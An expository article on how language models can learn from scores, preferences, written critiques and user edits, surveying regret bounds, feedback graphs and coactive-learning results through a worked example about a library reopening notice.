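# Critiques and Corrections as Training Feedback for Language Models

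## Scores, critiques and corrections: what each tells a learner

Training feedback for a language model is any judgement of the model's answers that its developers use to change how it answers later. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection, then gather judgements of its answers and adjust it so that good answers become more likely. These judgements usually carry little information, since each is just a number, a pass or fail mark, or a vote for one of two answers. People who use these systems often say what went wrong, and some fix the text themselves. Compiler error messages provide similar information about code. A written critique or a corrected answer can contain more information than a number, but it is less clear how much more, and whether a model can use the extra information.

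### The learning problem

A *prompt* is the text that a model receives, and a *response* is the text that it produces. The *policy* is the probability distribution over responses that the model gives for each prompt, so the same prompt may produce different responses. The *reward* is a number, here between 0 and 1, that measures how good a response is. The *feedback provider* judges the response and may be a person, another model, or a program such as a code interpreter. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup and allows the provider to return text alongside the reward.

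Learning goes in rounds. In each round the model gives a response and receives some feedback on it. *Regret* is the total reward lost, over all rounds, compared with always giving the best response. Suppose there are K possible responses and T rounds. Write r_t(y) for the reward of response y in round t, and y_t for the response that the model actually gave. In the form that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use:

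Regret(T) = max over y of [ r_1(y) + … + r_T(y) ] − [ r_1(y_1) + … + r_T(y_T) ]

This fits a single prompt that comes back every round. When the prompts change, theorists usually compare the learner with the best policy in some chosen set. In both cases, what matters is how fast regret grows with T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to T, the average stays the same and the learner keeps repeating its mistake.

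How fast regret can grow depends heavily on what the learner gets to see. Under *bandit feedback*, it finds out only how good its own response was. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of a row of machines sees only what the one she played paid. Daniely and Halbertal (2018), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, give the example of an internet advertiser who picks one commercial and learns only whether the user clicked on it. Under *full-information feedback*, the learner finds out how good every possible response would have been.

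### Four replies to one prompt

A librarian asks a model for a short notice about a library's reopening and gives it the date, opening hours and address. Suppose there are only four candidate replies, each with a fixed quality that the model cannot see.

| Reply | What it contains | Hidden quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cheerful announcement without date, hours or address | 0.2 |
| 2 | Hours and address, no date | 0.5 |
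| 3 | Date, hours and address | 0.9 |
| 4 | Date and hours, no address | 0.8 |

The model gives reply 1 and so loses 0.7 in that round. If it gave reply 1 ten times in a row, its regret would be 7.

*Scalar feedback* is a single number or a pass/fail mark for one response. An accurate rating of 0.2 for reply 1 gives the learner the value of that reply, but no information about replies 2, 3 and 4 or whether a better reply exists. A bare "fail" provides even less information than a numerical rating; Song and colleagues put a pass/fail mark at a single bit per attempt.

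A *preference* is a judgement that one of two responses is better, with no reason given. Suppose the model also writes reply 2, and the librarian prefers it to reply 1. The preference shows that reply 2 is better but not by how much, since the librarian would have chosen it whether it was worth 0.21 or 1.0. It also doesn't show that both replies are rather poor.

A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong with a response or how to improve it. The librarian writes of reply 1, "it omits the date." This gives the learner one fact about reply 1 but no number, not even the 0.2. If the learner can check the other replies for a date, it will find that reply 2 has the same flaw and that replies 3 and 4 do not. It then has good reason to prefer 3 and 4, but it cannot rank them against each other or be sure that the missing date was the only problem. If it cannot check, it learns about as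 much as it would from a "fail" on reply 1. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) models a learner that sees only written feedback and not the reward, and it explicitly assumes that the learner can interpret the text.

The model might also write a *refinement*, a new response written after reading the critique. Perhaps it adds the date and the hours, producing reply 4. This reply is better, but the librarian has not judged it, so there is no confirmation that the model fixed the right thing.

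A *correction* is a better response supplied by the feedback provider, who may write it from scratch or change the model's own response. A correction made by changing the model's response is called an *edit*. Suppose the librarian edits reply 1 into reply 3. Assuming that she edits to improve, this shows that reply 3 is better than reply 1 and gives the learner the full text of reply 3 to copy. It doesn't provide a score for either reply or any direct information about reply 4. The librarian would make the same edit if reply 4 were worth 0.1, and she could well make it if reply 4 were worth 1.0 but its wording hadn't occurred to her. A learner may infer that reply 4 is decent because it resembles reply 3, but the edit alone cannot confirm this.

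After full-information feedback the learner knows all four numbers: 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8.

Suppose the model gets the same prompt again and chooses at random among the replies it has no reason to avoid. After the rating or the preference, it drops reply 1 and picks among the other three, whose quality averages about 0.73. After the critique, if it can check for dates, it picks between replies 3 and 4, which average 0.85. After the edit, it gives reply 3, which has a quality of 0.9, the same as it would achieve with full information.

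That tie is partly luck, because the librarian's edit happened to produce the best reply, and the learner cannot tell that it did. If reply 4 had been worth 1.0, a learner that kept giving reply 3 would lose 0.1 in every later round, and a librarian who is content with reply 3 would never correct it.

### How fast regret can shrink

A learner can try every response when there are only four, but not when there are many, and the regret it can achieve then depends on the kind of feedback. The standard results concern the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee against the worst sequence of rewards. *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, He and Zhang, 2023) gives the rates for K possible responses over T rounds, which are of order √(KT) for bandit feedback and √(T log K) for full information.

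Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi argue that no bandit learner can do much better. Suppose K responses each succeed half the time, except for one that succeeds more often by a small margin, √(K/T). In T rounds the learner can try the average response only T/K times, which is too few to detect that margin. The learner therefore loses √(K/T) in a large share of the rounds, for a total of about T × √(K/T) = √(KT). They prove that the unavoidable regret is at least √(KT)/20 when there are at least as many rounds as responses.

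The Exp3 algorithm shows why regret grows more slowly with K when the learner sees every loss. Exp3 keeps a weight for each response, shrinks the weights of responses with high losses, and draws its next response in proportion to the weights. Under bandit feedback, it has to estimate the losses it did not see. It divides the loss it did see by the probability of having chosen that response, and counts all the others as zero. These estimates are right on average but very noisy. With step size η, the regret is at most ηKT/2 + (log K)/η, where the K in the first term comes from that noise. The best η brings this bound to √(2KT log K), which is the bandit rate up to a logarithmic factor. If the learner sees every loss, it needs no estimates, so the K drops out of the first term and the best η gives √(2T log K).

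With K = 1,000,000 responses and T = 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the bandit rate is about 100,000. Since no learner can lose more than 1 per round, the worst possible regret is 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. This makes sense, because a learner that tries a new response every round will have tried only one per cent of them by the end. The full-information rate is about 370, an average regret of under 0.04 per round. The bandit learner would need about 700 million rounds to get its average that low.

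A million is a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can produce. On the other hand, the rates assume that feedback on one response gives no information about any other. A real model generalises, so if it learns that one notice needs a date, it will probably put dates in others. Daniely and Halbertal study learners that may generalise in this way, in classification tasks with K possible labels. They prove that a learner told only "right" or "wrong" makes at most 8K log K times as many errors as one that sees the correct labels, provided that some rule in the set under comparison is perfect. Without a perfect rule, the factor is about √K, up to logarithms. The gap is nearly that large for some sets of rules but may be far smaller for others, and nobody has established how large it is for a large language model.

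Feedback can also fall between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues consider responses that fall into groups, where giving one response reveals the rewards of its whole group. With groups of sizes m_1, m_2 and so on, regret is of order √(T × [log(m_1 + 1) + log(m_2 + 1) + …]). If the million responses formed 100 groups of 10,000, that would be about 3,000, which is far enough below T to be a useful guarantee. Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, allow the groups to overlap and obtain similar bounds. Their bounds depend on the size of the largest set of responses in which none reveals the reward of another. A critique does something like this when one stated flaw lets the learner judge thousands of responses at once. The comparison is loose, because a critique such as "it omits the date" doesn't give the learner a reward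 for each of those responses.

When an edit comes without a score, the learner gets information about a response it did not give and no number for the one it did. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) shows that a learner can do without its own score. If every response's reward can be revealed by choosing some response, regret grows more slowly than T, at worst in proportion to T^(2/3). If no choice reveals the reward of some response, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. This happens with reply 4 if the librarian's edits always end at reply 3 and the learner sees no scores.

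When a model's individual mistakes each do little harm, a regret bound helps with oversight by limiting the total harm done during training. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, argues that with an accurate training signal, the total shortfall against a well-behaved model should stay within the order of √T times the damage possible before the next retraining. He notes that the proof needs convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, which neural networks do not have. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines a safety argument for an AI research agent. They acknowledge that the reasoning fails where a few errors could cause great harm.

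### Three ways to train on feedback

Regret theory mostly does not specify how a developer changes an actual model. Three methods come up often, and they need different kinds of feedback.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on prompts that the developer has paired with target responses. Each training step raises the probability of the target, one word fragment at a time. A correction can serve as the target, with no score needed, so training on the librarian's edit makes the model more likely to produce reply 3. Because probabilities must sum to one, at least one other reply becomes less likely. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per reply, every other reply does, including reply 4, which is also good.

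*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It measures both against a frozen copy of the model, usually the one from which training started, and the updates shrink as the gap between them widens. The pairs can come from ordinary preferences or from edits, since an edited text can be preferred to its original without anyone comparing the two, as with reply 3 over reply 1. Training the same bare-bones policy on that pair would leave the number for reply 4 unchanged.

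*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement-learning method: the model learns from rewards for responses it samples itself. The developer draws a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares every score with the group's average. If the group consisted of the four replies, the average would be 0.6, and the differences would be −0.4, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.2. Training makes replies 3 and 4 more probable and replies 1 and 2 less so. (The original version also divides the differences by the spread of the scores.) The four scores give full information only because the example has just four possible replies; for a real prompt, the group is a handful of an astronomical number of possible responses. With pass/fail marks, if every response in the group fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a model that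 succeeds once in a hundred tries, this happens to about 92 per cent of groups of eight.

A developer in that position would understandably want someone to point out the mistake or write the answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on three questions that the library example raises but doesn't settle. The first is how close critiques and corrections come to full information when there are too many responses to list, since even in the example the edit revealed nothing about reply 4. The second is how much faster real models learn from such feedback than from scores. The critique was worth about 0.12 more than the rating in the next round, but only to a learner that could check for dates. The third is which new biases a model picks up from the people and programs that correct it. A librarian who likes cheerful notices will make every notice she edits more cheerful, whether or not readers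 care.

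## Theorems on when one correct answer stands in for full information

A correction gives the learner full information if every prompt has exactly one right answer and all the other answers are equally wrong. Theorists call this setting *multiclass classification*. In each round the learner sees an example, such as a photograph, and chooses one of K labels for it. The right label has a loss of 0 and every other label has a loss of 1.

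Suppose there are 1,000 labels, only one of which is right, and the learner answers "wolf" to a photograph of a husky. If a teacher replies "husky", the learner can work out all 1,000 losses, which are 0 for "husky" and 1 for every other label. If the teacher replies only "wrong", the learner learns only that "wolf" has a loss of 1, and any of the other 999 labels could still be right.

A reply of "right" is as useful as a correction here, because it also reveals the loss of every option. But a learner with 1,000 options and no other clues rarely gets that reply. Daniely and Halbertal illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone picks one of K labels at random, and a player guesses repeatedly, hearing only "right" or "wrong" each time. Over her first K − 1 guesses, she is wrong at least (K − 1)/2 times on average. With 1,000 labels, that is at least 499.5 errors, whereas a player who is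 told the answer after her first guess makes at most one.

### The price of hearing only right or wrong

A learner that has seen a few huskies should be able to use what it learned to label the next one. Theorists model this generalisation with a set of *hypotheses*, which are rules that each assign a label to every possible example. Suppose there are N hypotheses and one of them is always right. The learner can choose the most common label among the remaining hypotheses for the current example, then discard every hypothesis that the feedback contradicts.

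When the learner errs, no more of the remaining hypotheses predicted the correct label than predicted the label it chose. The correction therefore eliminates at least half of them, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses makes at most log₂ N errors. If the learner is told only that its answer is wrong, it can discard only the hypotheses that predicted that answer. With K possible labels, these may be as few as one in K of those remaining, and the bound rises to about K ln N errors. For a million hypotheses and 1,000 labels, the bound is 19 errors with corrections and about 13,800 without.

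Counting hypotheses is crude, and it fails for infinite sets. Daniely and Halbertal instead use the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of errors that a worst-case sequence can force on the best deterministic learner that receives the right labels. Their bound of 8K log K for the case of a perfect hypothesis uses this measure. They also note that the ratio between the two error rates is at least (K − 1)/2 if the set contains every possible rule. For 1,000 labels, the worst-case ratio is therefore between about 500 and 55,000. Without a perfect hypothesis, the factor of √K is only about 32.

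Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) removed the logarithm from the first of these bounds in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*. They prove that a learner that can randomise its choices makes at most a constant times K as many errors as one that sees the right labels. For some sets, deterministic learners cannot avoid the extra log K. The result assumes one right label per example. It extends to the case where the best hypothesis errs r times, with at most on the order of K × (L + r) errors, where L is the Littlestone dimension. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds unless r does.

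The √K price turned out to be less settled. Earlier proofs that it is unavoidable relied on examples for which a large share of the K labels could be right at once, so they did not cover ordinary classification. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, filled this gap for finite sets of hypotheses. If each example has one right label, or at most a fixed number that does not grow with K, the best achievable regret under right-or-wrong feedback is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

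min( N + √T, √(KT log N) ).

If N is well below √(KT), the smaller term is N + √T. It grows with T at the same rate as for a learner that sees the right label every round, so bandit feedback adds only about N, regardless of the number of rounds. With 1,000 labels, a million rounds and 2,000 hypotheses, N + √T is roughly 3,000, compared with 31,600 for √(KT).

For larger sets the advantage disappears, and Erez and colleagues show why by hiding one pair of an example and its label among C possible examples. For each example, a default label is right a third of the time. For one example, which the learner can't identify in advance, some other label is right two thirds of the time. A learner that always gives the default label loses about T/C in total by missing this pair. A learner that searches for the pair needs about C × K tries and loses something on nearly every one. If C is about √(T/K),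 both learners lose about √(KT). A learner that saw the right labels would spot the pair after that example had come up a few times.

The favourable case, in which N is below √(KT), cannot occur for free-form text. The upper bound of Erez and colleagues assumes at least as many hypotheses as labels, so N can be below √(KT) only if there are more rounds than labels. In free-form text, each round is a prompt and each label is a possible response, and no language model will receive as many prompts as there are possible responses.

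### Fifty acceptable answers

A request for a library notice can have many acceptable answers. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, that 50 of them are acceptable, and that the librarian supplies one of the 50. A learner that treats her response as the only right answer gives it a loss of 0 and the other 999 a loss of 1. These losses are correct for 951 of the 1,000 responses but wrong for 49 of the 50 acceptable ones, or 98 per cent.

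The error is harmless on this one prompt as long as the learner then copies the librarian's version. It does harm when the learner applies the lesson to other prompts, or when the learner gives one of the other 49 responses and takes a differently worded correction as a sign of failure.

Corrections also have a smaller advantage over pass/fail marks here. A learner that guesses at random without repeating itself will fail about 19 times, on average, before it finds one of the 50 acceptable responses, compared with about 500 times if there were only one right answer.

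Daniely and Halbertal's bounds allow several right labels, but their full-information learner sees the complete list in every round. To match that, the librarian would have to write out all 50 notices. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) measure how much a learner loses when it sees just one right answer. They compare a learner that sees one acceptable response per round, a learner that also finds out whether its own response was acceptable, and a learner that sees the whole acceptable set. All three have the same information if there is only one right answer in each round, but they can perform very differently if there are more.

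Their example has a single prompt, three possible responses and three hypotheses. Each hypothesis marks a different response as unacceptable and accepts the other two. In every round the teacher shows the learner one acceptable response, chosen at random from the three. Whatever the learner does, it must give some response in at least a third of the rounds. Call that one response 1. A worst-case environment can then arrange matters as follows:

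| Response shown | Rounds out of 900 | Acceptable responses | Learner's errors if it gives response 1 a third of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 only | 200 |
| 2 or 3 | 600 | 2 and 3 | 200 |

The learner makes 400 errors, and more if it gives response 1 more often. The hypothesis that accepts responses 2 and 3 is wrong about the acceptable set in only 300 rounds. The regret is therefore at least 100 over 900 rounds, or T/9 over T rounds, so it never levels off. The learner can't adapt, because what it sees is random and would look the same whichever response the environment had singled out.

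A learner that sees the whole acceptable set has regret of at most log₂ 3, about 1.6, however many rounds there are. In the intermediate case, which is more useful in practice, the teacher shows one acceptable response and also says whether the learner's own response was acceptable. Regret then grows no faster than √(T log T) for a fixed number of responses and a given set of hypotheses, so adding a pass/fail mark to the correction is enough to make the problem learnable. Editors leave out this mark when they rewrite a draft without saying whether the original was acceptable.

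The linear loss occurs only when no hypothesis is perfect. If one of the N hypotheses describes the acceptable set correctly in every round, a learner that sees only one acceptable response makes at most log₂ N errors, which means at most one error in the example with three hypotheses. A language model is unlikely to contain a perfect rule for what counts as a good notice.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers prompts with many correct answers, of which the learner sees one. It shows that supervised fine-tuning, the usual training method, can fail even where learning from single answers is possible, as can other methods that maximise the likelihood of the answers shown. The paper proposes an alternative that answers nearly as well as the demonstrator. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for what is correct.

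### Partial credit

So far a response has been either acceptable or not, but real notices are good to different degrees. In classification there are only K possible patterns of losses, one for each label that could be right, so naming the right label picks out the pattern. If each response can have any quality between 0 and 1, a teacher who names the best one leaves all K numbers open. The learner knows only that no other response is better. (It may not even know that, since many corrections improve on the original without being the best possible.)

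Copying corrections can give poor results even if every correction is perfect for the person who wrote it. Suppose half the library's staff want a formal notice and half want a playful one, and the learner can't tell who is asking. Each group rates its favourite style 1 and the opposite style 0, and everyone rates a plain notice 0.9. If the staff always rewrite the notice in their favourite style, no correction is ever plain. A learner that copies the corrections averages 0.5, so it permanently loses 0.4 per round compared with the plain notice. A learner that received only honest ratings, and tried all three styles, would eventually settle on the plain notice.

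### Feedback graphs

There are many cases between seeing one loss and seeing them all. Theorists describe them with a *feedback graph*, which Mannor and Shamir introduced in *From Bandits to Experts* (2011). The graph has a dot for each response, and an arrow from one response to another if giving the first reveals the loss of the second. An arrow from a response to itself, or *self-loop*, means that the learner sees the loss of that response when it gives it. Under bandit feedback, every dot has a self-loop and there are no other arrows. Under full information, the graph has every possible arrow.

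If every response has a self-loop, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order √(αT), up to logarithms, where α is the size of the largest set of responses with no arrows between them. Since α is 1 with full information and K, the number of responses, with bandit feedback, this formula matches the standard rates for both. For 1,000 responses and a million rounds, √(αT) is 1,000 when α is 1, 10,000 when α is 100, and about 31,600 when α is 1,000.

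Alon and colleagues achieve this with an adapted version of the Exp3 algorithm. It divides each loss by the probability of seeing it through any choice, rather than by the probability of choosing that response. Each extra arrow raises the probability of seeing a loss and makes the estimate less noisy.

Matters change when self-loops are missing. Alon and colleagues call a response *strongly observable* if it has a self-loop or if every other response has an arrow to it. A response with some incoming arrows that meets neither condition is *weakly observable*. If all responses are strongly observable, the √(αT) rate still holds, but one weakly observable response is enough to raise it to T^(2/3). A few cases show how much depends on which arrows are there:

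| What the learner sees | Order of regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Every loss | √T |
| Every loss except its own | √T |
| Its own loss, and every loss if it gives one special response | √(KT) |
| Its own loss only | √(KT) |
| Nothing, unless it gives one special response that always fails but reveals every loss | T^(2/3) |
| Some response's loss never | T |

Alon and colleagues illustrate the second row with a police officer who stands in one of K places each day and prevents any crime there. Each evening she gets a report of every crime committed elsewhere. She never finds out whether her presence prevented a crime, yet she can learn where to stand almost as fast as if she did.

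The T^(2/3) arises because the learner must take losses to get information. Suppose it uses the special response that always fails for n rounds. It loses about n in those rounds, and its estimates of the other responses' losses are then off by about 1/√n, so it loses about T/√n afterwards. The total is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which makes the total of order T^(2/3) as well.

It is hard to say which graph corresponds to a correction. If there is only one right answer, a correction reveals every loss, so the graph has every possible arrow. Otherwise, when the librarian turns one reply into another, the most generous reading is a single arrow from the original to her version, and even this assumes that the learner knows how good her version is. Suppose that she also scores the original, so that each response has a self-loop and one arrow to its correction. Any such graph contains a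 set of at least a third of the responses with no arrows between them, so the worst-case regret falls by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, up to logarithmic factors. If every edit ends at the same response, α only drops from K to K − 1.

A correction therefore hardly helps if the learner treats it as just one more observed loss. Most of its value has to come from what the learner can infer about responses that nobody has scored or written, and a feedback graph does not represent such inferences.

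The theorems also fit imperfectly because the learner doesn't know the graph, since it doesn't know what the librarian would have written in place of the replies it didn't give. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) shows that if the learner never sees the graphs and an adversary chooses the losses, strong observability no longer guarantees that regret grows more slowly than T. A learner that sees its own losses can still get the bandit rate by ignoring the arrows. If the losses instead come from a fixed distribution and every response is observable, the learner can achieve regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) without seeing the graphs.

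Selection is also a problem. Dividing by the probability of observing a loss gives the right average only if that probability doesn't depend on the loss itself. Editors write responses they think are good, so the losses observed through edits will mostly be low.

### Naming the prompt instead of the answer

Some teachers can't supply a better response but can say what the response would have been good for. The librarian might say that the cheerful notice without a date would make a fine greeting for the library's home page. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) call this a *hindsight instruction* in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*. Their motivating example is a robot in a house. Few people can specify the movements that would have taken it to the right room, but anyone can describe where it went.

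In each round of their model, the learner receives an instruction and a context, such as a plan of the house, and produces a response. The teacher then writes an instruction that describes the response. The learner never sees a correct response or its own reward, which is the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the original instruction.

In the worst case, a sentence from a teacher isn't much more informative than a pass/fail mark. Misra and colleagues construct an example with K responses and two instructions, A and B. The teacher describes all but one of the responses as A half the time and as B half the time. She describes the remaining response as A with probability 1/2 + √(K/T). This is the best response to A, and any other response is best for B. Each wrong choice is √(K/T) worse than the best one.

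As in the standard bandit argument, the learner cannot try every response often enough to detect a bias of that size, so it chooses wrongly in a large share of the rounds. For any algorithm, there is a world of this kind in which regret is at least √(KT)/8 with probability at least 9 per cent, if K ≥ 22 and T ≥ 434. Expected regret is therefore of order √(KT).

This teacher can give only two different descriptions, so each carries at most one bit. Real descriptions can carry more, and the theorem doesn't rule out that they help. But it shows that feedback in the form of instructions guarantees nothing unless the descriptions of different responses are related in a way the learner can use.

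Misra and colleagues then assume such a relation. They summarise each response, in its context, by d numbers, and each instruction by another d numbers. The probability that the teacher describes response y in context s with instruction x is the sum of the products:

P(x | y, s) = f₁(x) g₁(y, s) + … + f_d(x) g_d(y, s).

This is a *low-rank* assumption, and d can be far smaller than the number of responses. The learner knows the response features g and has to learn the instruction features f. Under this assumption, a description of one response carries information about every response with similar features, including those the learner has never given.

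Their algorithm, LORIL, fits f to all the descriptions so far. It then adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response and gives the response with the highest total. The bonus is larger for responses whose features are less like those of earlier responses. With features of bounded size, regret is of order √(dT log(T|F|)), up to further logarithms, where |F| is the number of candidate functions for f. The bound no longer depends on the number of responses K.

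Much of this depends on knowing g. Misra and colleagues call the problem without it "substantially harder" and leave a sharper analysis open. The set F of candidates for f must also contain the true function, and log |F| could be large if F is rich. For a language model, g would have to be a representation of text that already captures everything relevant to how the teacher describes that text. A pretrained model may provide something close to this, but the theorem assumes that g is given.

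LORIL also has to find the highest-scoring response in every round, which is easy for a short list but very hard for all possible texts. Misra and colleagues suggest drawing a batch of candidates from a second model and picking the best, but they do not test this. In a synthetic task that met all their assumptions, LORIL had 12.3 per cent less regret than the next best method, averaged over three runs. Its advantage was 4.8 per cent over five runs in a task where the learner had to pick the image that matched a written instruction. The low-rank assumption did not hold in that task, and the learner had to use features from a separately trained network. In both tasks the learner chose from a list, so the method remains untested on responses too numerous to list, where dropping K from the bound would matter most.

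## User edits: theorems and tests with simulated users

People who edit a draft usually improve it without producing the best possible text. The theorems on classification don't cover such edits, because they assume that the teacher supplies a right answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proposed a model that does, called *coactive learning*. In each round, the learner responds to a prompt and the user returns a response she likes better, though not necessarily the one she would like best. Neither response comes with a score.

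One of their examples is web search, where a response is a ranking of pages. If a user sees the results A, B, C and D and clicks on B and D, the learner can treat the ranking B, D, A, C as her correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this on records of 16 students who had used Google to answer ten questions. They moved clicked pages to the top of each ranking, then scored the original and new rankings using relevance judgements from five other people. The new ranking was better for about 60 per cent of queries, worse for about 10 per cent, and identical to the original for most of the rest.

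### Learning from partial improvements

Write U(y) for the quality of response y to the current prompt, y* for the best response, and ȳ for the response that the user returns. The user's feedback is *α-informative* if, in every round,

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α × [ U(y*) − U(y) ], with α between 0 and 1.

α is the minimum share of the possible improvement that the user delivers. Suppose the best reply has a quality of 0.9, and the librarian edits reply 1, with a quality of 0.2, into reply 2, with a quality of 0.5. She gains 0.3 out of a possible 0.7, which satisfies the condition for any α up to about 0.43.

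Shivaswamy and Joachims give a simple algorithm for this setting, the *preference perceptron*. It describes each response by a list of numbers, its features φ(y), which also depend on the prompt. One feature of a notice might be 1 if it contains a date and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm keeps a weight for every feature, starting at zero, and scores a response by the weighted sum w·φ(y). In each round it gives the response with the highest score, receives the edit, and updates the weights:

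w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y).

If the librarian only adds a date, the weight for dates rises by 1 and the others stay the same. Every response with a date now scores higher, for this prompt and all later ones.

The proof assumes that quality is a weighted sum, U(y) = w*·φ(y), with hidden weights w* that are the same for every prompt. Let R be the maximum length of any response's feature vector. The argument has three steps.

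1. The learner's weights grow slowly. Each update adds a vector of length at most 2R. The learner gave the response with the highest score, so the edit cannot score higher, and the update never points in the direction of the current weights. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds the length is at most 2R√T.
2. Every improvement moves the weights towards w*. An update raises the product w·w* by exactly U(ȳ) − U(y), so after T rounds this product equals the total improvement from all the edits.
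3. The product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most 2R‖w*‖√T, where ‖w*‖ is the length of w*. Each edit gains at least α times the regret of its round, so the total regret is at most this amount divided by α.

Dividing by T gives

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

If the learner still had large losses after many rounds, the edits would still be making large improvements, and the weight vector would have to be longer than the first step allows.

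This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.02 for α = 1 and 0.2 for α = 0.1, even with a million possible responses. The bandit bound gave no guarantee for the same numbers. However, if a user's edits are weaker, so that α is ten times smaller, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many rounds.

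The linear-utility assumption makes this possible because it lets the learner use an edit of one response to learn about all the others that share its features. Someone has to supply features that capture everything the user cares about, and the learner, like LORIL, has to find the highest-scoring response in every round. If it gives a different response, the first step of the proof can fail.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. In their worst case, every prompt has its own feature, so an edit on one prompt doesn't help with the next. Average regret is then of order 1/√T even if the user returns the best response every time. Perfect corrections therefore guarantee a smaller constant than partial ones, but not a faster rate.

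Some edits fail the α condition, for instance by making the text worse. The bound adds their shortfalls, averaged over all rounds and divided by α, and this term doesn't shrink with time unless the bad edits become rarer. In a test on Yahoo search data, regret approached zero when the simulated corrections followed a linear model, but levelled off above zero when they followed actual relevance labels, which no linear model fits perfectly. Regret with α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret with α = 1, because many corrections improved the ranking by more than the required minimum.

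*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extends the α condition to other kinds of feedback, including short instructions to a robot. The method converts each piece of feedback into a loss for every possible action. "Avoid doors", for instance, gives a loss of 0 to every path that stays farther from doors than the robot's choice, and a loss of 100 to the rest. Total regret is then of order √T/α for any kind of feedback, if some policy can satisfy almost all of it. This is close to a theorem about critiques, but it takes the conversion from words to losses as given. In the tests, a program computed the "verbal" hints from the features of the paths, so the robot never had to interpret a sentence.

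Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) apply coactive learning to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They argue that an edited text is usually not a gold-standard example to copy, and require only that it improve on the draft.

### Three signals in one edit

Coactive learning uses an edit only as a comparison. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that the same edit can provide three training signals: a target for supervised fine-tuning, a preference pair for DPO, and a cost for reinforcement learning. This cost is the *edit distance*, the number of words the user inserted, deleted or replaced, which is 0 if she leaves the draft alone.

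The amount of editing is only scalar feedback, and it measures the user's work rather than the harm an error could do. Correcting the date in a library notice takes only a one-word edit, but the wrong date could send readers there when the library is closed.

Misra and colleagues define the optimal policy by this cost. It keeps the expected amount of editing low without moving too far from the original model. The probability it gives to a response y is proportional to

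π_ref(y) × exp(−c(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the original model's probability for y, c(y) is the expected cost of editing y, and β sets how strongly the policy must stay close to the original. A response that the original model never gives is therefore never optimal, however good it is.

Their analysis of the first two signals makes two assumptions about the user. The first is the *balance equation*. Write q(y′|y) for the probability that the user turns y into y′, and π* for the optimal policy. Then for every pair of responses,

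q(y′|y) / q(y|y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

If the optimal policy gives reply 3 four times as often as reply 2, the librarian must turn reply 2 into reply 3 four times as often as the reverse, so she must sometimes make a good notice worse. People do make such mistakes, but it is a strong assumption that they make them in exactly these proportions. The assumption is mainly used to justify DPO, which normally assumes that the larger the difference between two responses, the more reliably people choose the better one. The balance equation implies that pairs of drafts and edits follow the same pattern.

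The second assumption is that the user turns any draft into the single best response with probability at least γ.

Together these give the *contraction lemma*, which bounds the distance between the edited texts and the optimal policy. If that distance is D for the drafts, it is at most (1 − γ) × D after editing. Distance here is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. The bound holds because at least a share γ of the edits ends at the best response whatever the draft was, so the drafts can influence only the rest. Drafts that already follow the optimal policy still follow it after editing, because the edits in the two directions cancel out.

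### The limit on imitation

Suppose the optimal policy gives one particular notice almost every time and the original model gives it half the time, so the distance between them is about 0.5. If users reach the best notice with probability 0.8, a model that imitates their edits perfectly is at most 0.1 from the optimum. If users reach it with probability 0.1, the limit is 0.45, so imitation may remove only a tenth of the original distance.

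More data does not remove this floor, because a larger sample only makes the model match the edited texts more closely. If a librarian leaves nine drafts in ten untouched and turns the tenth into the best notice, 55 per cent of her final texts are the best notice. A model trained on a million of them will learn to produce it at the same rate.

The lemma gives an upper limit on the gap, so the actual gap can be smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the user's edit doesn't depend on the draft. The balance equation then implies that the edited texts already follow the optimal policy, so imitation can reach that policy even when γ is small. Imitation works less well when the user often keeps most of a bad draft.

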